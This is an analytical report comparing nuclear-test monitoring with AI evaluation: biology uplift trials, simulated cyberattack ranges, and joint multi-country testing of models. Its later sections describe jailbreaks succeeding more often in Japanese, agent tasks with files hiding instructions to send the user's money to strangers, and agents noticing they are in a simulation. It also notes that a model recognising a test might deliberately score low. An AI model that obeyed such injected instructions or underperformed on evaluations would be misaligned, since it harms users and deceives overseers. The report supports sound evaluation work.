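Efforts to monitor nuclear tests began with a dispute over data. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada and the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products below the surface. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT.) *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 km away had detected the shock, then changed the figure to 3,700 km after seismologists protested. The new figure relied on a doubtful recording from Alaska.

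In July 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect violations of a test ban. They agreed that explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans would be easy to detect. Underground tests would be harder, because seismic waves were the only signal that would escape. The experts considered a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts, which would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10%. Soviet experts expected about 20 of these events a year and American experts about 100.

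This limited consensus soon came under strain. In early 1959 American officials presented data from new tests suggesting that the network would perform worse than the experts had thought, and Soviet officials suspected a political motive. By 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. The two countries and Britain then signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests. The ban covered the tests that states could detect from a distance. Public alarm about radioactive fallout also pushed governments towards the ban, so seismologists deserve only part of the credit.

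In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. This created a new dispute, because American officials believed that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. A common formula for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test there should register at about 6.1. But seismic waves lose less energy in the old, hard rock beneath Kazakhstan than beneath Nevada, so the same explosion could register up to 0.4 higher. An analyst who applied a formula based on Nevada could overestimate a Soviet test by a factor of about three.

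American scientists without a government mandate helped to settle the matter. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. The Los Angeles Times reported that July, in *The World* (1986), that seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, had installed about a dozen instruments near Semipalatinsk, the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site. Amramina and Pilipenko argue in *Sovetsko-amerikanskii proekt* (2018), a Russian history of the project, that it showed both governments that mutual monitoring worked, helped to refute the accusations of cheating and restarted stalled negotiations.

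The sequence of events fits their claim. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed a wider international exchange of detailed seismic recordings. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they agreed on the inspection rules that brought the 150-kiloton limit into force. But the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The scientists could enter Kazakhstan because a political decision had allowed it, so the stations are poor evidence that science can persuade an unwilling government.

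### How seismologists identify an explosion

Seismologists can tell most underground explosions from earthquakes because the two move the ground differently. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every station first records a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. The slip also produces stronger shear waves than an explosion does. These waves shake the ground at right angles to their direction of travel.

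For larger events, a standard way to tell explosions from earthquakes is to compare two magnitudes, one measured from fast waves that pass through the body of the Earth and the other from slow waves that travel along its surface. An explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with body waves of the same size, so explosions stand apart from earthquakes when analysts plot one magnitude against the other. Nobody has carried out a nuclear test deeper than about three kilometres, so analysts can also rule out a test if the event began well below that depth.

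Smaller events are harder to identify, and there are more of them. More than 10,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and roughly ten times as many reach magnitude 3. Small events produce surface waves too faint to measure at long distances, so analysts compare compression and shear waves at nearby stations. Analysts also cannot use seismic data alone to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, such as a large mining blast. They need to detect radioactive gas or carry out an inspection to tell the two apart.

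A state can also try to hide a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity. In theory, this can weaken the seismic waves by a factor of up to about 70. By the formula above, a five-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would register at about magnitude 3.1 with the full reduction, instead of 5.0.

Over the decades, scientists became able to detect smaller nuclear tests. In a 1969 study summarised by Console, leading seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, judged that tests of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere and that tests of one to ten kilotons were easy to detect in most regions. Tests below one kiloton were hard to detect. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the test-ban network could detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, provided that the tester did not muffle them. The network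 was still unfinished in October 2006, when more than 20 of its seismic stations detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton.

### The Group of Scientific Experts and its three tests

The network grew out of a proposal from two young Swedish researchers. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. In July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events.

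The group worked until 1996, and Dahlman chaired it from 1983. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, Dahlman (2013) stresses that the group's work committed no government to negotiate. This made it easier for rivals to take part. Experts from the United States and the Soviet Union attended from the early sessions, and a later report of the Conference on Disarmament also lists participants from Iran and Pakistan. By 1978 the group had settled on a basic design with more than 50 stations around the world, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it.

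They then tested this design on a worldwide scale, mostly by using natural earthquakes:

| Test | Participation | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Stations sent basic measurements of each signal to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Stations also exchanged full recordings, with a fourth centre in Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Primary stations sent data continuously to a single centre near Washington |

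Using earthquakes let participants check the whole system without revealing anything about their weapons. Each test exposed weaknesses in the design. After the second, the group replaced its several data centres with one and divided the stations into two tiers. Countries joined as the work went on. A 1996 progress report to the Conference on Disarmament records that China had begun to supply additional data to the third test.

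Diplomats began negotiating a complete test ban in 1994 under a mandate to take the group's work into account, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted the group's design for a seismic network, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The treaty's other three networks, which detect sound in the oceans, sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases, follow the same model. The trial data centre's software and many of its staff moved to the treaty's centre in Vienna.

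*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. The group did not determine when the treaty came. The Acronym Institute attributes part of the delay to China, which wanted to continue testing, and to France, which wanted to keep the option of testing until after its presidential election in May 1995.

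Good monitoring has not brought the treaty into force either. That requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have either not ratified or revoked their ratification. The United States and China signed in 1996 but never ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023 (CTBTO, *Frequently asked questions*). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that the country might need tests to keep its weapons reliable, and that small tests could escape detection. The second argument had some basis, because the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no seismic network can detect them all. The Senate still did not ratify after the network had recorded three North Korean tests and Secretary of State John Kerry had, in 2014, called the treaty's verification system one of the great accomplishments of the modern world (Mackby 2014, *The CTBT*).

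The treaty has still had some effect. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. In the 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested.

### What carries over to AI

The work of the Group of Scientific Experts is probably the most useful precedent for AI. Its members developed a common method before governments were ready to negotiate, and practised on events that were not secret. AI testing institutes could do something similar with old or open-weight models, since the results would reveal little about any country's current position. The ozone treaty shows that states can start with a modest limit while the evidence is incomplete, if they also agree on how to revise that limit.

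As with AI, a few companies in a few countries controlled the production of CFCs. But those companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Frontier models have no such substitute, because many of the abilities that make them dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, are also the ones that customers and governments want. CFCs also gave no country a military advantage. Governments could therefore treat ozone depletion as a shared problem more easily than they can AI.

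Physics also made both older agreements easier to verify. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so a scientist can measure their concentration without permission from the country that released them. The shock from a large underground nuclear test crosses borders within minutes. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal. A satellite may show a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. Checking compliance with a limit on training would probably need the host country's cooperation, as the American instruments in Kazakhstan did.

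AI also changes faster than nuclear testing did. The basic design of 1978 was still sound in 1996 because earthquakes and explosions had not changed, and better computers only made them easier to detect. The United Nations University points out that AI capabilities can change fundamentally within months. If a group took 20 years to perfect a particular test of AI, the systems it was designed for would no longer be in use. The group would do better to agree on procedures for choosing, running and replacing tests.

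Finally, outsiders depend on AI companies for much of their data. Ozone negotiators depended on industry for knowledge of substitutes, but not for measurements of how much ozone was left. Seismologists could challenge the official account of the Rainier test because they had their own instruments. Independent AI researchers can challenge a developer in this way only over models they can run, which excludes those a company keeps for internal use.

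## Controlled studies of what AI systems can do

Researchers test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network by staging an attempt in a laboratory or on a simulated network. They have no natural events to observe, whereas seismologists could practise on natural earthquakes. The two main designs are uplift studies and capability evaluations.

### What the two designs measure

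In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that can use AI and one that has only the internet, and give both the same tasks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. Researchers often express the result as a ratio. If 20% of the AI group and 10% of the other group finish a task, the uplift is 2. Such a study comes close to measuring the marginal risk that Bommasani and his co-authors wanted policymakers to focus on, but the result applies only to the kind of people who took part and the models they used.

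In a capability evaluation, researchers give a model a goal, some tools and a limited amount of computing power, run it several times and count the successes. They can repeat this on every new model without recruiting participants. A single success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. The score also does not measure how much a person would gain from using the model, since they may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

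Neither design measures the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to commit one, what materials they can get and how well others defend themselves.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,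 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected:

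| Completed the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

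The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true rate with AI could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter lower to more than two and a half times as high, although the estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. Other results also suggest that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

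A sceptical government can cite this trial with good reason. In the planned comparison, people with AI did slightly worse, despite having eight weeks with some of the best models available, without filters. The pooled estimate makes an uplift above 2.6 unlikely. The result also weakened a common argument for the risk, which is based on test scores. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, one of the people who ran the trial notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. After seeing how little such models helped novices, several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

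A cautious government can cite the same numbers. A trial that would miss a doubling of the success rate about two times in three cannot rule one out. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of the interval corresponds to about 17% with it. People in the AI group got further even when they did not finish, and some might have finished with more time. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

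For mid-2025 models, the sceptical government has the better case, because the trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the researchers had expected. But the trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people with more training. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a single project, so a participant who completed every task would still have been far from producing a weapon.

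The trial may still have reduced disagreement about biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of that risk converged into a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Some of this convergence may reflect the familiar tendency to move towards the group rather than the trial's results. The same forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that negotiators should not assume that risk rises in proportion to uplift.

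Rival governments also have some reason to trust how Hong and colleagues ran the trial. An independent statistician assigned the participants using public random numbers that outsiders can check. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. However, one of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

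### Missing skills or bad advice

The reason AI helped so little matters to negotiators because it affects how quickly the result goes out of date. One explanation is that people lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how they gain by doing laboratory work and cannot easily learn from text. If this is the main obstacle, better chatbots will not remove it soon. The other explanation is that the models gave poor advice, a problem that newer models may already have corrected.

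Comparisons between desk work and laboratory work seem to support the first explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks that needed only a computer. Participants in the laboratory trial also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

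But AI has not always had a large effect on digital tasks. The same review cites an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and non-significant advantage in planning a biological threat, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Both used older models than the 2026 study, but the tasks also differed, so the contrast does not prove that better models caused the larger effect.

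*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the laboratory trial published in November 2026, gives more direct evidence of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their co-author read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group made this decision correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which suggested that lack of manual skill was the main problem. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%.

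Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift, which seems plausible but is still a prediction. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, in which case 41% overstates what the others would have achieved with better advice. A model that gives a researcher the right answer may also fail to explain it to a novice.

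Some biologists go further and doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists therefore rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. Their argument is an expert judgement about what a determined person could learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory work. The trial measured what 153 volunteers learned in eight weeks. Most of them failed with or without AI, which is a reason for caution about calling the barrier a myth.

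Only a new trial could settle the question, but no one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller or shorter. One of these, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), studied employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, who had no experience of this kind of work.

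The time a large trial takes is a greater obstacle than its cost. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which is comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology test for AI. But a team of four spent more than a year on it, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's author proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. This would work only for models whose developers can tighten the safeguards after release, which excludes open-weight models.

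Britain may now have the means to run such trials. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's purpose is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. If it tests models from the companies that help fund it, other governments will probably ask how independent the results are.

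### The simulated attack on a company network

Cyber evaluations avoid many of these difficulties because a model can carry out the whole task itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones for such evaluations. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

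In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

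A move from three successes to six looks like a doubling of ability. But ten runs are a small sample of all the runs a model might make, and the underlying success rate could be quite different from the observed one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which underlying rates are compatible with a result. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of runs, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

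where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, *z*²/*n* is 0.384. The centre of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192)/1.384, or 0.356, and the margin on each side is 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)/1.384, or 0.248. The interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
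| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview in April; GPT-5.5) | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 (newer Mythos Preview) | 60% | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 30% | 22–40% |
| 60 of 100 (hypothetical) | 60% | 50–69% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap from 31% to 60%. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small samples directly, gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Nobody could say with confidence from these runs alone that the newer version was better. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, the intervals would not overlap.

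There is other evidence that the newer version had improved. It was the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs.

Ten runs are also enough to show that an attack of this kind is possible. Even if Mythos Preview's underlying success rate in April was only 11%, someone who ran it ten times would have had about a 68% chance of at least one success, if the runs were independent and nobody noticed the failures. A government worried about attackers who can keep trying may care less whether the rate is 11% or 60% than that it is no longer zero.

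### Newer cyber results

Later tests have used more tasks. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, set it 226 hacking challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 32–45% and 11–20%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. However, this assumes that the challenges, which Irregular chose, are a fair sample of the hacking tasks that matter.

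AISI has also run The Last Ones on open-weight models. In AISI's internal cyber tests, these models lagged six to ten months behind the frontier in 2025, and AISI has since found a smaller lag. It cautions that these results do not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, a limit on what companies may release would delay access to these abilities for less time, because anyone could soon download a model with the same abilities.

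AISI tracks the pace of change by estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend. The exact pace is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the finding of rapid growth does not depend on one unusual result.

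### From a test score to an agreed threshold

An agreement between governments could set a limit on AI models, such as a ban on releasing any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. To set such a limit, governments would need a test, a score that counts as too dangerous, and a reason to trust the score. Current evaluations do not adequately provide any of these.

Test conditions differ from real ones, which can make a test overstate or understate the danger. AISI's test networks have no staff or software defending them, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The UK government, which has been trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence, also warns that tests in artificial settings give a limited understanding of real use. In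 biology, a test can understate the danger if participants make less use of AI than an attacker would. About 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine, whereas a determined attacker might spend months learning to use the tools well.

Many tests have also become too easy. When models scored below experts on biology questions, a company could cite the scores as evidence that its model was safe, but that argument no longer works. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that an unreleased model outperformed every expert on its virology test. In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt. A threshold set at that level would cover every leading model.

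Harder tests can replace old ones, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier results. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. In biology, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026, partly because tests that use tidy images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

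Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to draw out a model's abilities. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In the simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and the best models' results were still improving at that limit. A state that wanted its model to pass could test it with a low token limit and basic tools. An agreement would therefore have to specify the token limit, the tools and the exact version of the model, since the two versions of Mythos Preview performed differently under the same name. Even then, a model that recognised the test might score below its real ability.

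A rival government also cannot check a company's score on a cyber test if the company keeps the questions or the marking method secret. Companies have good reasons for this secrecy, because publishing a test could help attackers and allow future models to learn the answers. Hong and colleagues' trial is easier to trust in this respect, because they registered their plans and described their methods in detail. Joint tests by several countries' institutes could allow governments to share a method without publishing it.

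Even if both sides trusted a test, they would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A rule might restrict any model whose true success rate on The Last Ones is above 50%. With ten runs and a 95% interval, zero or one success would show that a model was below the limit, and nine or ten would show that it was above. Two to eight successes would be inconclusive, and the results for both versions of Mythos Preview fall in that range. Both versions would therefore be restricted if developers had to prove that their models were below the limit, but neither would be if regulators had to prove that models were above it.

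Companies already face this choice when they apply their own thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, a term from its safety framework. A "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden on showing that a model is safe, and a government that feared falling behind might reject it. More testing would make the choice matter less often. With 100 runs, only results from 41 to 59 successes would leave the question open.

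## Tests run jointly by several countries

A government that tests an AI model itself does not have to rely on a reassuring score from a company with a product to sell or a rival government that may be hiding its progress. Its staff know which questions the model received, can read everything the model wrote in reply, and can change a setting to see whether the score changes. If several governments with different interests run the same test and get the same score, it could be false only if they all lied or all made the same mistake.

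If every institute uses the same flawed questions, their scores will agree and still be wrong. A joint test can show that a result is reproducible, but governments also need a reason to think the test measures the danger they care about.

Getting matching scores takes a lot of preparation. The institutes need the same version of the model, the same prompts, the same limit on answer length and the same scoring rules. If the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task by itself with tools such as a web browser, the tools must also behave the same way. If the institutes work in several languages, each translation must pose the same problem as the original.

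### The network of institutes

Most published joint tests come from a network that government institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

The members adopted their current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation.

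The network has published three joint exercises:

| Published | Leaders | Models | Tests | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Public tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | 14, in one test |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; Britain for the cyber tests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking; two cyber tests | 10 |
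| July 2025 | Singapore; Britain for the cyber tests | Two unnamed models in each part | 156 agent tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; two cyber tests | 9 |

The United States became less involved over time. It co-led the first exercise, helped analyse the cyber results of the second and did not take part in the third, although it was still a member in July 2026.

### Same model, different scores

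The first exercise was a rehearsal meant to compare testing methods, and the scores mattered little. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public tests that were probably already too easy for leading models.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

| Team | Arithmetic problems | Reading comprehension |
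|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |

On the arithmetic test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. If a treaty had set a limit of 92%, the same model would have passed in one country and failed in another.

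The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, not because of an error. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and refined its instructions for this test, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. None of the three scores is the correct one, because each measures the model's performance with a different amount of effort by the tester. A government worried about underestimating a model would want the highest score. The teams suggested reporting a range of scores across prompting methods and registering the method before testing begins.

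### Testing in ten languages

For the second exercise, the network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore's institute used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders, on average, judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 points of those in English.

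The gaps between languages were larger than average for jailbreaking, where a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In tests by Japan's institute, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English. The figures for the other model were 33% and 23%. A safeguard that passes an English test may therefore be much weaker in another language, and a country testing only in its own language would be unlikely to notice.

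Translation and differences in national law also caused problems. The Malay version of a prompt requesting forged handwriting used a more innocent word that means "copy". Another prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so Canadian graders could not treat the request as misconduct. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Some of its other Telugu answers were so garbled that they counted as harmless, but they are weak evidence of how the model would behave if it understood the request.

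Vij and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a single run per language and that most languages had few graders, with only one for Telugu.

In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain's institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on a test the French institute had developed for internal use. The model made 800 attempts on Cybench and 130,000 on the French test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for either test, but notes that agreeing on the prompts and software beforehand saved time that had gone into reconciling results in the first exercise.

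### Testing agents

The third exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Some of the 156 tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that one model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, far below the rates in the previous exercise.

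Seah and colleagues cautiously suggest that models are much less safe as agents than in conversation. However, the scoring had also changed, so the pass rate measured competence as well as safety. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it could not use the tools or if it refused to help. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Part of the drop in the pass rate therefore reflects agents' lack of skill with the tasks.

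The small number of tasks also makes the results imprecise. With 156 tasks and one run, each model's pass rate in a given language has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The two models together passed about 40% of tasks in English and about 35% across all languages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The simulated tools also caused problems. An imitation of the software site GitHub did not accept ordinary GitHub search commands, so agents that used them failed. In the English tests, agents appeared to realise at least seven times that they were in a simulation. One agent created a false identity as asked, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. It is unclear whether an agent that behaves this way in a test would refuse the same request in real life.

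The cyber part of UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a rough idea of which settings matter. Teams from Britain, Australia and the European Union ran two open-weight models on the same two public tests, then each varied different settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no further successes, but this will not hold for every model, since more recent ones were still improving at far higher limits in AISI's simulated networks. Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

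### How far human and automated graders agreed

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so the institutes also used AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human graders. In the multilingual exercise, the verdicts differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on 5% or fewer in four of the ten languages. In the agent exercise, one judge's verdicts differed from the human graders' on an average of 23% of tasks and the other's on 28%, with a high of 41%.

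A low overall rate of disagreement can hide many missed harmful answers. The Japanese institute published a full breakdown for 800 answers to one set of prompts. The judge and the humans disagreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 59 cases, or 7%. All 59 were among the 111 answers that the humans had found unacceptable, so the judge had missed more than half of the harmful answers. The overall rate was low only because most answers were harmless. A typical miss was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

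The true gap may be wider, because the Japanese graders could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In the agent exercise, the main grading sheet did not show the judges' verdicts, which may partly explain why disagreement increased.

Human graders can also be inconsistent. A French grader and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. A treaty that relied on such judgments would need several graders for each answer and a rule for settling disputes. Alternatively, it could use tests in which success can be checked objectively, such as whether the model obtained a password.

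### Who ran the models

The network made results more comparable partly by having one institute run most of the tests. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated the test, in one language each. The other members graded answers that Singapore sent them. This removes differences in set-up, but it also removes much of the reason for a joint test, because most governments are again relying on tests they did not run themselves. The first exercise and the cyber part of the third, where several institutes ran the same tests, are closer to what governments that distrust each other would need.

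In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published record of each exercise to establish who did what. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Because Canada is a wealthy country, national income does not fully explain the pattern. It is unclear from the documents whether the two countries chose this role.

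This division of work may also have affected quality. In the agent exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya, the participant most familiar with Kiswahili, had little control over how the judges worked, and no Indian institute took part.

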